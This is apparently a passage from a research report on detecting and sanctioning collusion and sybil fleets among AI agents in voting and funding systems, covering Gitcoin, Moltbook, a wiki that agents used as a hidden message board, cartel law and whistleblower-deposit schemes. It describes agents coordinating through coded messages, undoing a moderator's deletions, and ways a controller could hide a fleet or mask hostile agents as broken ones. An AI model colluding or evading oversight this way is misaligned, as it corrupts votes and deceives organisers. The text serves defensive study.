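Many of the flagged donors were hoping for an airdrop, a distribution of free tokens to people who have used or supported a project. Some projects had hinted that donors might receive one. Gitcoin's policy was to count people who donated in the hope of an airdrop as sybils only if they used several accounts. But a detector cannot directly measure how many accounts a person has. When a reader asked whether all 16,000 flagged donors were really sybils, a Gitcoin organiser said they had been "deemed as sybil", but added that some airdrop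 hunters were simply new users.

Newness was a large part of the problem, because a detector has little evidence that an account with little history is honest. Gitcoin lifted the squelch automatically once an account had built up a richer and more "human" record. This takes few resources to run and requires no hearing, but it helps only in later rounds, so a person who was squelched after joining to support one project in the fourteenth round could not regain their say in that round.

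The fourteenth round had an appeals process that handled about 42 cases, but these came from projects that Gitcoin had refused to admit, not from the 16,073 flagged donors. Gitcoin rejected 22 appeals, accepted 10 and passed 10 on to the hosts of other rounds, so nearly a third of the 32 it decided itself succeeded. This does not show how donors would have fared, but it suggests that Gitcoin often corrected its first decisions when someone challenged them.

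Sybil donations can also bring suspicion on a project that never asked for them. Gitcoin's *Fileverse Grant Deactivation* describes a project repeatedly reported for receiving such donations. Gitcoin took no action at first, because airdrop hunters may donate to a project without its knowledge. A reviewer later found that the project's owner had donated at almost the same time as a set of sybil accounts, and that those accounts had other attributes in common. Timing alone would be weak evidence, since many people donate when a round opens or closes. Gitcoin was right to require evidence connecting the owner to the accounts, because a rule that punished every beneficiary would let anyone remove a rival by sending it suspicious donations. The same rule on an agent platform would let anyone remove a rival agent by having a fleet of reviewers rate it.

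The organisers also considered checking donors in advance instead of filtering them afterwards. They imagined a game with 100 players, 20 of them fake. Strict verification might give 20 people a full voice and another 20 a partial one, which would exclude at least 40 of the 80 genuine players. Detection might flag 15 players, two of them wrongly, and so exclude only 2.5 per cent of the genuine ones. By the estimates above, Gitcoin's actual detector wrongly excluded at least 14 per cent in the same round. One participant in the discussion preferred verification because, after detection, the organisers could only guess whether the remaining 85 players were genuine.

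### A round revised twice

By its Beta Round of April and May 2023, Gitcoin was using both methods. A donor had to donate at least $1 and score at least 15 on Gitcoin Passport, which awards points for evidence that the donor is a real person. Gitcoin then removed suspected bots, accounts known from earlier rounds, and projects' donations to themselves. It published the results for discussion before asking members to ratify them, so the discussion thread records some of the mistakes.

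The simplest involved the $1 minimum. Thousands of people had given exactly 1 DAI, a token designed to be worth a dollar. Its price moved between about $0.998 and $1.002, so more than half of these donations fell just short and did not count at first. Nobody had suspected these donors of anything. The minimum had looked harmless, but it was set at an amount that many people had reasonably chosen to give. The organisers lowered it to $0.98.

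Another project, JobStash, noticed that its first donation was missing. An organiser looked up the donor and found a Passport score of 18.46 and no sign of sybil behaviour. A software error had dropped that donation and apparently a handful of others, and Gitcoin corrected them. The error was found because JobStash knew which donation to ask about and the organisers had kept a record of the decision on each donor.

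Flags were harder to contest. A small climate project reported that only five of its nine donations had counted. The organisers replied that one donor had no Passport, one had given about 90 cents, and the sybil filter had caught the other two. The project learned that the filter had removed those two donors, but not what they had done. In the same discussion, a volunteer data analyst said he could not vote to approve the results because Gitcoin had not published how it chose the accounts to flag. An organiser offered to share scripts and data with people who asked.

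Gitcoin revised the results twice before the vote. For the final version, the organisers looked for suspicious rings on a visual map, investigated them by hand, and tested outside analysts' tools to find ones that would catch likely sybils, in Gitcoin's words, "without too many false positives". A climate grantee still wrote to Gitcoin that he was completely sure the tools had flagged some of his genuine donors. He had an interest in the outcome, but he may also have known some of the donors personally, and the organisers did not.

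Reusing lists from earlier rounds saves work but can repeat their mistakes. During the discussion, the analysts reported finding many accounts in the Beta Round that had been labelled as sybils in an airdrop by Hop, another blockchain project. One error could deny an honest person an airdrop and then a say in several funding rounds. Agreement between two lists is also weaker evidence than it seems if one was copied from the other.

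### Many agents, few principals

Gitcoin wanted one donor per person, so each extra account broke a rule. On platforms for AI agents, running many accounts may be normal. Moltbook, a social network for agents that went viral in early 2026, lets them post, comment and vote on one another's contributions. The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to the public. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Fortune (2026) quoted Wiz's Gal Nagli describing the network as "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

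That is a useful correction to the site's headline number, but it is not evidence of 17,000 frauds. Moltbook did not limit how many agents a person could register. Someone might run one agent for work, another for a hobby and several more as experiments, without pretending that they belonged to different people. A limit of one agent per owner would have forced the site to remove at least 1,483,000 agents, or 98.9 per cent. A detector that treated every additional agent as a sybil would have flagged just as many, without evidence that their owners had deceived anyone.

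The average also does not show how the agents were distributed among owners. A single user with a short script could have registered a million of them, leaving the other owners with an average of about 29 each. Every owner could also have had exactly 88.

Anyone with the database could easily count principals, because it linked agents to their owners. If Moltbook had wanted to hold a vote with one ballot per owner, it could have grouped the agents by owner and counted each group once, without calling anybody dishonest. Detecting deception is a different task, because it means finding owners who opened several accounts to hide how many agents they ran, and the table of owners would list those accounts as separate people. The figure of 17,000 could therefore overstate the number of principals. The site also didn't check whether an "agent" was a program, so some may have been people typing.

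The open database also exposed the keys that agents used to log in, so an outsider could post as any agent on the site. Wiz said this raised questions about the integrity of posts, votes and scores while the database was open. An agent that suddenly joined a bloc might have been colluding, or someone might have stolen its key, in which case excluding it would punish the victim of the theft.

In the ERC-8004 registries, counting agents per account can mislead in both directions. The top 1 per cent of accounts own 58.5 per cent of registered agents on Ethereum but only 12.1 per cent on BSC. Yet flagged reviewers wrote 96 per cent of all reviews on BSC, despite the less concentrated ownership there. On Base, the account linked to Nookplot would have looked like the owner of nearly 7,000 agents on the day it registered them, although it was handing almost all of them to others.

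DAO ballots also do not show whether an AI was involved. DuPont searched for sybils in 7.2 million DAO votes from accounts whose owners were anonymous. DuPont also mentions a governance bot that Xu and colleagues built with reinforcement learning, a method that trains a program by rewarding good choices. The bot could automate a DAO's decisions or advise the people making them. An account run by the bot would cast the same vote as an account whose owner followed its advice. Forty owners who had never met would also vote alike if they all took the bot's advice. Event Horizon's lopsided ballot on its own voting power was ambiguous in the same way.

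### The wiki that agents took over

In September 2026 the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that thousands of AI agents had been using a small German wiki as a message board. The agents described themselves as OpenAI models working on web research tasks, and they posted answers and requests for help about 18,000 times in six weeks. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident. Defenders could use the wiki to test the signs of coordination they might look for in a vote, although nobody was voting there.

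*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026), a single-author preprint, analyses the wiki's public records, which contain 14,591 revisions. Much of the paper's value is in its account of how the first analysis went wrong.

Murtuza first tested timing, because agents that coordinate might edit the same page close together more often than chance would predict. The test counts how many pairs of revisions made to the same page within 24 hours of each other came from two different agents. It then shuffles the agents' names among the revisions 2,000 times, recounting after each shuffle. If the real count is higher than nearly all the shuffled counts, chance is an unlikely explanation.

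The first version of the test gave a misleading result because the program had already removed every pair by a single agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore had to come from different agents, but the test put the probability of this happening by chance at about 1 in 2,000, which looked like strong evidence of coordination.

For example, suppose agents A and B make four edits to a page in the order A, A, B, B. These edits form six pairs, four of which join different agents. The faulty test keeps only those four, so the real names score four out of four. If a shuffle changes the order to A, B, A, B, only two of those four pairs still join different agents. No shuffle can score more than four, so the real names will nearly always look exceptional. On a large wiki, the test would report coordination even if every agent had worked alone.

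Murtuza noticed the mistake because the number of cross-agent pairs was identical to the total number of pairs. If the program had accidentally let a few other pairs through, the result would have looked more natural and the error might have gone unnoticed. A defender who used such a test in a vote would find coordination in every electorate, including an entirely honest one.

The corrected test selected pairs of edits regardless of who had written them. It left out eight very busy pages, such as the wiki's front page, and agents with fewer than five edits. Of the 27,162 remaining pairs, 24,052 (88.6 per cent) came from different agents. If 606 agents edited equally often, two edits picked at random would come from different agents about 99.8 per cent of the time. The real share was also significantly lower than the shares produced by shuffling the agents' names, so agents were more likely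 than chance to follow their own edits. The test therefore found same-agent clustering instead of cross-agent coordination. Murtuza got the same result with lower and higher limits on the number of edits per agent.

### Why timing and content disagreed

Murtuza's search of the revisions' text, however, found words that suggested messages between agents in 4,320 of the 13,692 revisions in the main analysis, or 31.6 per cent. An earlier search for ordinary words such as "message", "reply" and "contact" had found only 33. The agents had their own vocabulary, including "relay", "cohort", "timer" and the numbers of the rounds in their task, which Murtuza discovered only by reading a sample of what they wrote.

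The new search probably found real messages, but the check on it was fairly weak. All 132 revisions sampled from the matches contained at least one of the search terms that Murtuza trusted most, so the weaker terms were not producing many matches on their own. The check did not measure how many messages the search missed, or how often an agent used a word like "confirmed" without addressing anyone.

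Timing and content gave different results because they measured different things. An agent building a long page of links may save it ten times in an hour, which produces 45 pairs of edits by the same agent, and the timing test counts all of them against coordination. An agent that leaves an answer for others may save the page only once. Others can use the answer without editing anything, so the most useful kind of cooperation may leave no pair. A reply on another page would not count either.

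The timing test also measures only whether different agents edited together more than chance would predict across the whole wiki, so a lot of ordinary editing can hide a smaller amount of deliberate cooperation. Of the revisions with relay messages, 73 per cent came directly after another agent's edit to the same page and within 24 hours of it, compared with 62 per cent of all revisions. This comparison was not a test against chance, and busy pages may account for some of the gap. Still, it suggests that timing is more informative when combined with content than when averaged over all revisions.

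Leaving out the busiest pages may have widened the disagreement. Murtuza had a good reason to exclude them, because including just eight raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, and those pages would have dominated the result. But agents looking for one another would naturally go to a page that everybody visits, and the eight included the front page.

Some of the other errors hid real behaviour. One step discarded agents with few edits before checking for restored pages, even though the check was meant to find agents that appeared once to restore a deleted page. Another step failed to match deletions to pages because the page names differed between two files. After fixing these and other errors, Murtuza linked 62 restored pages to earlier deletions by the wiki's volunteer moderator, and found that 53 different agents had restored them. The agents may have encouraged one another,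 but agents with the same model and task could also have reacted to a missing page in the same way without any agreement.

Pages had on average 0.6 fewer revisions in the week after a deletion than in the week before. Murtuza reads this as a sign that deletion discouraged the agents, but the result needs caution despite its tiny p-value. A moderator deletes a page because someone has just written on it, so the week before a deletion tends to be unusually busy, and activity would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. Comparing the deleted pages with similar pages that the moderator had not yet reached would better estimate the effect.

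The records label 3,103 identities, but the number of agents is uncertain because some agents may have used more than one name. The data included too few network addresses to show which identities belonged to the same agent. If some pairs counted as different agents were really one agent, the same-agent clustering was stronger than the test showed.

Unlike the other records, the wiki has a known likely controller. Learning that OpenAI ran the agents would have established that they deserved one vote in total. It would not have revealed that they were exchanging answers, since most fleets under one controller never do this. The content of their messages revealed the exchange.

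## How law and institutions move from suspicion to sanction

Matching votes can justify suspicion, but they seldom prove an agreement. Competition courts have faced the same problem for decades, because rival firms often raise prices together without agreeing to. The rules these courts developed suggest how a voting organiser might move from noticing a pattern to punishing someone for it.

### Parallel conduct and plus factors

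Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, but it doesn't forbid rivals from acting alike, which lawyers call parallel conduct. According to Faegre Drinker's *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007), the Supreme Court implied in two early cases that parallel conduct alone could sometimes prove a conspiracy. By 1954 it had ruled that parallel conduct was not illegal in itself, even when each firm knew how the others were likely to respond.

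The Court returned to the problem in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). Customers had sued four regional telephone companies that allegedly controlled at least 90 per cent of the local market. They complained that all four had obstructed new competitors in similar ways and had stayed out of one another's territories. One chief executive had said that entering a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar, "but that doesn't make it right". The trial court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, which could explain its conduct without a conspiracy. An appeal court revived the case, but the Supreme Court agreed with the trial court that it should be dismissed.

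As Souter explains, the standard of evidence rises as a case proceeds. To start a case, the plaintiff must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just facts consistent with one. To reach a trial, the plaintiff needs evidence that tends to rule out independent action. At trial, parallel conduct counts as evidence of an agreement but does not prove one by itself.

Courts screen claims at the start because defending a case is expensive. Souter cites an estimate that exchanging evidence can account for as much as 90 per cent of the cost of litigation, so defendants can feel pressed to settle even weak claims. Someone who runs one honest agent faces a similar problem, because answering an investigation may cost them more than the vote was worth.

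Plus factors are facts that point to an agreement rather than just similar behaviour. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that defendants are entitled to win before trial unless there is evidence of them. One example is conduct that is against a firm's own interests unless its rivals do the same. Another is a change too elaborate to be a coincidence. Both sides in *Twombly* accepted that a court could infer a conspiracy if several competitors made complex, unprecedented price changes at the very same time for no other discernible reason. Souter also quotes a legal treatise that looks for behaviour unlikely to result from chance or from "independent responses to common stimuli".

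The early filter lets some real conspiracies escape, because proof of an agreement is usually in the defendants' files, which the plaintiff can't see until the case goes ahead. A voting organiser has the same difficulty, since a suspected controller holds the instructions and signing keys that would show who runs the agents.

### Where agents differ from firms

The phrase "common stimuli" fits the 40 honest agents that share one model in the invented vote, so a rule that required more than matching votes would protect them.

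Some plus factors are weaker evidence of collusion when the suspects are agents. Forty firms are unlikely to adopt the same elaborate price list on the same day by coincidence, but forty copies of a model can write the same elaborate amendment in the same minute without communicating. A vote against a principal's own interests is also weaker evidence, because the model may have misread the proposal, and every copy may have made the same mistake.

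Investigators can also benefit from the ability to copy agents. Idowu and colleagues suggest that auditors replay past interactions under altered conditions, which is impossible with a human cartel. Suppose the fleet in the invented vote runs on the same model as the 40 honest agents, and fresh copies of that model support the proposal 30 per cent of the time, as the honest agents did. About 21 of the 70 agents on that model would be expected to vote for the proposal, but 42 did. If the agents voted independently, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a million votes.

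This would show that something other than the model had influenced the votes, but not what, because 30 separate principals who each wanted the proposal to pass would produce the same gap. It also would not identify which of the 42 supporters belonged to the fleet.

Competition law distinguishes collusion from common control. In *Copperweld* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a company cannot conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns. An organiser who suspects that one party secretly controls several voting agents should likewise look for evidence of that control rather than of an agreement among the agents.

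### Five mechanisms from cartel enforcement

Idowu and colleagues sort the methods that people use against collusion into five groups and propose a version of each for AI agents:

| Mechanism | Used against people and firms | Proposed for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans from bidding, prison | Lower scores, loss of tools, exclusion |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first to confess, rewards for informants | Immunity for the first agent to report, agents paid to find collusion |
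| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical checks on bids and prices | Activity logs, overseer agents, random audits |
| Market design | Sealed bids, easier entry for newcomers | Simultaneous moves, limited messaging, a mix of models |
| Governance | Outside observers, signed declarations, staff rotation | Independent audits, documentation of agents, a human power to shut them down |

Leniency has a strong record against firms. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

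Other methods are harder to apply to voting. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which pricing programs learned to collude. Collusion almost disappeared as the researchers raised a penalty for charging more than the market average. That penalty needs no proof of an agreement, because a high price harms customers with or without one. A vote for a proposal is not harmful in itself, so a similar penalty in an election would punish voters for their opinions.

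The mechanisms can also conflict. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents pseudonyms that change over time, so that colluders cannot form stable partnerships. But they point out that the threat of punishment works only if identities are stable. An organiser could resolve this by hiding the agents' identities from one another while keeping a private record of who is who.

Three problems affect all five groups. The first is attribution, because investigators may not be able to trace a collusive outcome to a particular agent or training decision. A voting organiser has the simpler task of finding the principal. But if a model began to collude without instructions, the principal would be penalised for behaviour they never asked for.

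The second problem is that an agent's identity can change. Idowu and colleagues point out that no accepted rule says how much a developer must alter a banned agent before it counts as a new one. A sanction on the principal would still apply however many new versions appeared, but only if the organiser knows who the principal is, and anyone controlling sybils takes care to hide that.

Finally, organisers have to tell collusion from cooperation. Idowu and colleagues recommend baselines for each setting instead of one universal threshold. Agent voting is a new application, and they concede that in new applications nobody may know what honest behaviour looks like.

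### Paying agents to report

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rewarded reporting on embodied agents, which control real or simulated robots. Every agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins. If one member of a colluding group reports the others, a manager checks the report, confiscates the deposits of the accused and gives them to the reporter. With deposits of 1,000 and a group of five, a successful reporter gains 4,000.

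Several rules protect the scheme from abuse. A reporter must put down a second deposit, equal to the first, and loses it if the manager rejects the report. Only the first valid report earns a reward, and only if it arrives before the damage begins. A ring signature, which proves that someone in a group signed a message without revealing who, hides the reporter's identity from the other colluders and the manager.

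In the main simulation, ten agents competed for tasks worth 100 each, and two to five of them colluded to monopolise tasks or block the others' way. Liu and colleagues ran each configuration 1,000 times. Without collusion, the agents completed 70.5 per cent of tasks. This fell to 62.3 per cent when two agents blocked the others' way, and returned to 70.5 per cent with reporting.

Each test of malicious reporting included two false accusers and one genuine whistleblower. The manager confirmed the genuine report and rejected both false ones. A false accuser finished with about 6,000, compared with 7,000 for an honest agent, because it lost its deposit.

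Collusion depended heavily on the size of the deposit and on the model. With no deposit, every agent colluded. At a deposit of 1,000, agents running on a Gemini model stopped colluding when the researchers set the randomness of their answers to zero, while agents on a DeepSeek model needed 2,000. Removing protection of the reporter's identity at a deposit of 1,000 raised the DeepSeek agents' collusion rate from 63 to 85 per cent.

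Liu and colleagues recommend deposits of at least 2,000, but their mathematical guarantee would require far more. It holds if the deposit is at least half the number of tasks multiplied by the profit on each. With 1,000 tasks worth 100 each and no costs, that is 50,000. The low collusion rates therefore reflect how three models responded, and another model might respond differently.

The researchers also tried the scheme on two robot arms and a small robot car. Without it, one arm offered the car a share of the profit for blocking the other arm, and the car started an auction between the two arms. With the scheme in place, the agents avoided collusion and declared that they were not colluding.

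### When a false report pays

Liu and colleagues argue that a sufficiently large deposit makes false accusations unprofitable. Their own formula does not support this. Suppose someone falsely accuses k agents, each deposit is D, and the manager wrongly believes the report with probability p. The accuser gains kD if the manager believes it and loses D otherwise, so the expected profit is

p × kD − (1 − p) × D = D × (p(k + 1) − 1).

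The deposit multiplies the whole expression, so raising it makes a profitable lie more profitable. Whether lying is profitable depends only on whether the manager's error rate, p, exceeds 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of agents accused. With one accused agent, the manager would have to be wrong more than half the time. The threshold falls to 20 per cent with four accused agents, and to 2.4 per cent with all 40 honest agents on the shared model. Larger deposits also increase what an honest agent loses when the manager makes a mistake.

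An organiser could make the reporting deposit grow with the number of agents accused. If accusing k agents required k deposits, a false accusation would be profitable only if the manager believed it more than half the time. However, a genuine whistleblower in a pact of 30 would then have to deposit 29,000 to report the other 29.

The scheme therefore depends on accurate verification, but the experiment did not vary how accurate the verification was. The manager in Liu and colleagues' design checks a report by watching whether the accused then behave as the reporter predicted. That is reasonable for robots, because an honest robot has little reason to park in front of a rival's workspace. In a vote, someone with a copy of the shared model could predict that most of the 40 honest agents would oppose the proposal. If 28 of them did, a careless manager would treat the match as confirmation and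 hand over 28 deposits, even though the reporter had shown only parallel conduct.

A useful report would need evidence that honest agents could not have produced by voting alike, such as a signed promise to pay for a vote or a record of the payment. Copied messages are poor evidence, since an agent can write both sides of a conversation. Idowu and colleagues add that checking many doubtful reports could overwhelm the system.

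Reporting would also do little against a hidden fleet of agents run by a single controller. The controller pays all the deposits and decides what every agent reports, so no independent agent is left to report the collusion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less effective against agents that act irrationally or can coordinate strongly outside the system.

### Choosing the consequence

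Because verification can fail, an organiser needs to consider what each consequence would do to an agent that turned out to be honest:

| Consequence | What a mistake costs an honest agent | What the organiser can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Closer review | Its principal's time and some privacy | Further checks, but not the time already spent |
| Disclosure of the controller | Its principal's privacy, and perhaps safety from pressure | Nothing, once others have the information |
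| Reduced weight | Part of its vote | All of it, if a recount is still possible |
| Time-limited quarantine | Most of its influence for a fixed period | Later votes, and the current one if a ruling comes in time |
| Exclusion | Its whole vote, and possibly its deposit and reputation | The deposit and reputation, but seldom a vote that has closed |

Wrongly disclosing who controls an agent may be harder to correct than wrongly halving its vote, although disclosure looks milder. An organiser can restore a vote's full weight after an appeal, but nobody can make an employer forget which agent belongs to an employee. Checking privately who controls an agent avoids much of that harm.

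The stages in *Twombly* suggest how much evidence to require for each response. Matching behaviour can justify a closer look. Reducing an agent's weight or quarantining it should require some sign of a common controller or an agreement, such as shared signing keys. Excluding it should require evidence that tends to rule out the innocent explanations, including a shared model. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar escalation, from closer scrutiny of uncertain flags, through audits and restricted communication, to sanctions when confidence is high. They would also choose some audits at random, which catches agents that behave well only when they expect a check and lets an honest principal be audited without being accused.

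### Broken agents and hostile ones

Johnson's design for shared knowledge bases adds a distinction between malfunctioning and malicious agents. Random errors, such as badly formatted entries or erratic votes, suggest a software fault, while systematic bias related to the quality of the entries suggests hostility. An agent that seems broken goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. Quarantine does not count as an offence, so the agent can participate fully again once it is repaired.

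Hostile agents face sanctions that escalate from warnings to limits on activity, then loss of privileges, and finally a ban. Breaches that involve coordination count more heavily than bad content, so an honest agent mistaken for a member of a voting bloc would quickly face the harsher sanctions.

The distinction between broken and hostile agents seems worth making, but honest agents that share a model are neither. Their errors are systematic because the model makes the same ones every time, so Johnson's test might classify them as hostile. A hostile controller could also add random mistakes to make its agents look broken.

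Quarantine also has a time limit, after which an agent that nobody has repaired faces the ordinary sanctions. That makes sense for a faulty program, but an agent that is suspected only because it resembles others has nothing to repair, so it would be sanctioned by default. When collusion is suspected, the organiser should instead release the agent at the time limit unless better evidence has been found.

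There is no evidence for any of this yet, because Johnson's simulation never triggered a sanction and did not separately test how broken agents are handled. Johnson accepts that the case for sanctions remains speculative.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

An honest principal can correct a mistake only after learning of it, and telling the agent may achieve nothing because many agents keep no memory between sessions. Johnson would publish each agent's status for agents and operators to look up, and would contact the operator at the higher levels of the ladder. In a vote, contact at those levels comes too late, because even a temporary loss of weight can last the whole ballot. The organiser should contact the principal before the first restriction takes effect, or at the same time if waiting would let a fleet decide the result.

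The notice also needs to give specific reasons, because a principal can't answer a notice that says only "suspicious activity". If it says "your agent's votes matched those of these 29 agents, and one account funded all 30", the principal could explain that the account belongs to a currency exchange. But detailed reasons also help colluders avoid detection next time. One compromise is to show each principal all the evidence about their own agent, while an independent reviewer examines the full detector.

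Someone other than the person who raised the flag should hear the appeal. When an agent disputes an accepted entry, Johnson requires a new panel with none of the original reviewers, and the same rule would suit disputes over sanctions. Idowu and colleagues likewise argue that a team that trains agents to perform well should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion. A second review can change the outcome, as it did for nearly a third of the project appeals that Gitcoin decided itself in its fourteenth round.

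A successful appeal may affect more than one agent. In the earlier example, the lenient filter wrongly flagged 16 of the 40 agents on the shared model. If one of their principals shows that the model explains the match, the organiser should reopen the other 15 cases, even if their principals never appealed.

An agent sanctioned by mistake should regain its reputation as well as its voting weight. In Johnson's formula, an agent with nine good outcomes and one bad one scores 10/12, or 0.83. If the mistaken sanction counts as another bad outcome, the score falls to 10/13, or 0.77. Lifting the sanction without deleting that entry would leave the agent with less influence in every later vote.

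### When the vote closes first

Appeals often take longer than the vote itself. An organiser could avoid having to rule on every case by setting the disputed votes aside and checking whether they could change the result. But it is not enough to compare the totals with all of the disputed votes counted and with none of them counted.

In the invented vote, the first detector flagged 24 fleet agents and 14 honest ones. Suppose again that all 14 honest agents opposed the proposal. It passes 59 to 41 if every flagged vote counts, and 35 to 27 if none do. But it fails 41 to 35 if the honest agents win their appeals and the fleet agents lose theirs.

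A result is safe only if the winning side would still win after the organiser restored every disputed vote against it and none in its favour. Here the proposal leads by 8 among undisputed votes, and 14 disputed votes were cast against it. If 8 of those were restored on appeal, the vote would be tied and the proposal would fail.

When the disputed votes could change the result, the organiser can announce a provisional result and wait to act on it. A DAO could delay a payment until the appeals are over, and a knowledge base could mark an entry as disputed. If the decision can't wait, the organiser could act on the result and hold a new vote afterwards, although that does not help if the money has gone.

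A bloc that expects to lose could delay the result by having some of its own agents flagged and then appealing. A fixed deadline for appeals would limit this, as would a single joint hearing for agents with the same evidence against them. If the deadline passes without a ruling, the organiser needs a default. Counting the disputed votes keeps honest voters from losing their say because of a slow process, but it also counts the votes of a fleet that may be colluding. For an irreversible payment, the better default may be to leave the money where it is and vote again.

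### Requiring controllers to declare their agents

Many of these disputes would disappear if every controller declared its agents. An organiser could then give a fleet one vote under a one-vote-per-principal rule, and nobody would have to infer control from funding or voting patterns. Honest agents on a shared model would benefit too, because the organiser would have a record of their separate principals.

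A declaration can also make deception easier to punish. Firms that bid for public contracts sometimes have to certify that they have not consulted their competitors. Idowu and colleagues note that this does not stop secret talks, but it makes prosecution easier because a false certificate is itself an offence. A controller who falsely declared 30 agents independent would likewise have broken a clear rule. The organiser would have to prove common control, but would not need to interpret the votes.

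The burden falls mainly on people who comply. A principal with one agent has to document who owns it and keep the record current. If the organiser publishes that record beside the agent's votes, an employer or a large investor can see how the agent voted and put pressure on the principal. Johnson likewise describes how publishing votes makes auditing easier but exposes voters to retaliation. Johnson's middle course is anonymous voting in which each agent can verify that the organiser counted its vote.

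A private register would reduce the exposure of principals' identities, because a registrar could learn who controls each agent and tell the organiser only which agents belong together. Principals would still have to trust the registrar to keep the information safe. Such records can be exposed, as when Moltbook left a database linking agents to their owners open to the public.

Disclosure also does not stop a controller from lying. If two controllers each run 30 agents and only one declares them, the honest controller gets one vote and the other gets 30. Suppose a liar who is caught loses all 30 votes and nothing more. Lying then yields more votes on average than disclosing, unless the chance of detection is at least 29 in 30, or about 97 per cent. If the chance of detection is one in two, deterring the lie would also require taking away more than 28 future votes and preventing the controller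 from returning under another name.

Requiring disclosure therefore makes most sense where the organiser can check it or has something to withhold. A DAO that lends voting power to an agent can ask who controls it and take the power back if the answer proves false. In an open vote where anyone can register under a pseudonym, compulsory disclosure could reduce the votes of honest controllers without affecting those who hide their fleets of agents.
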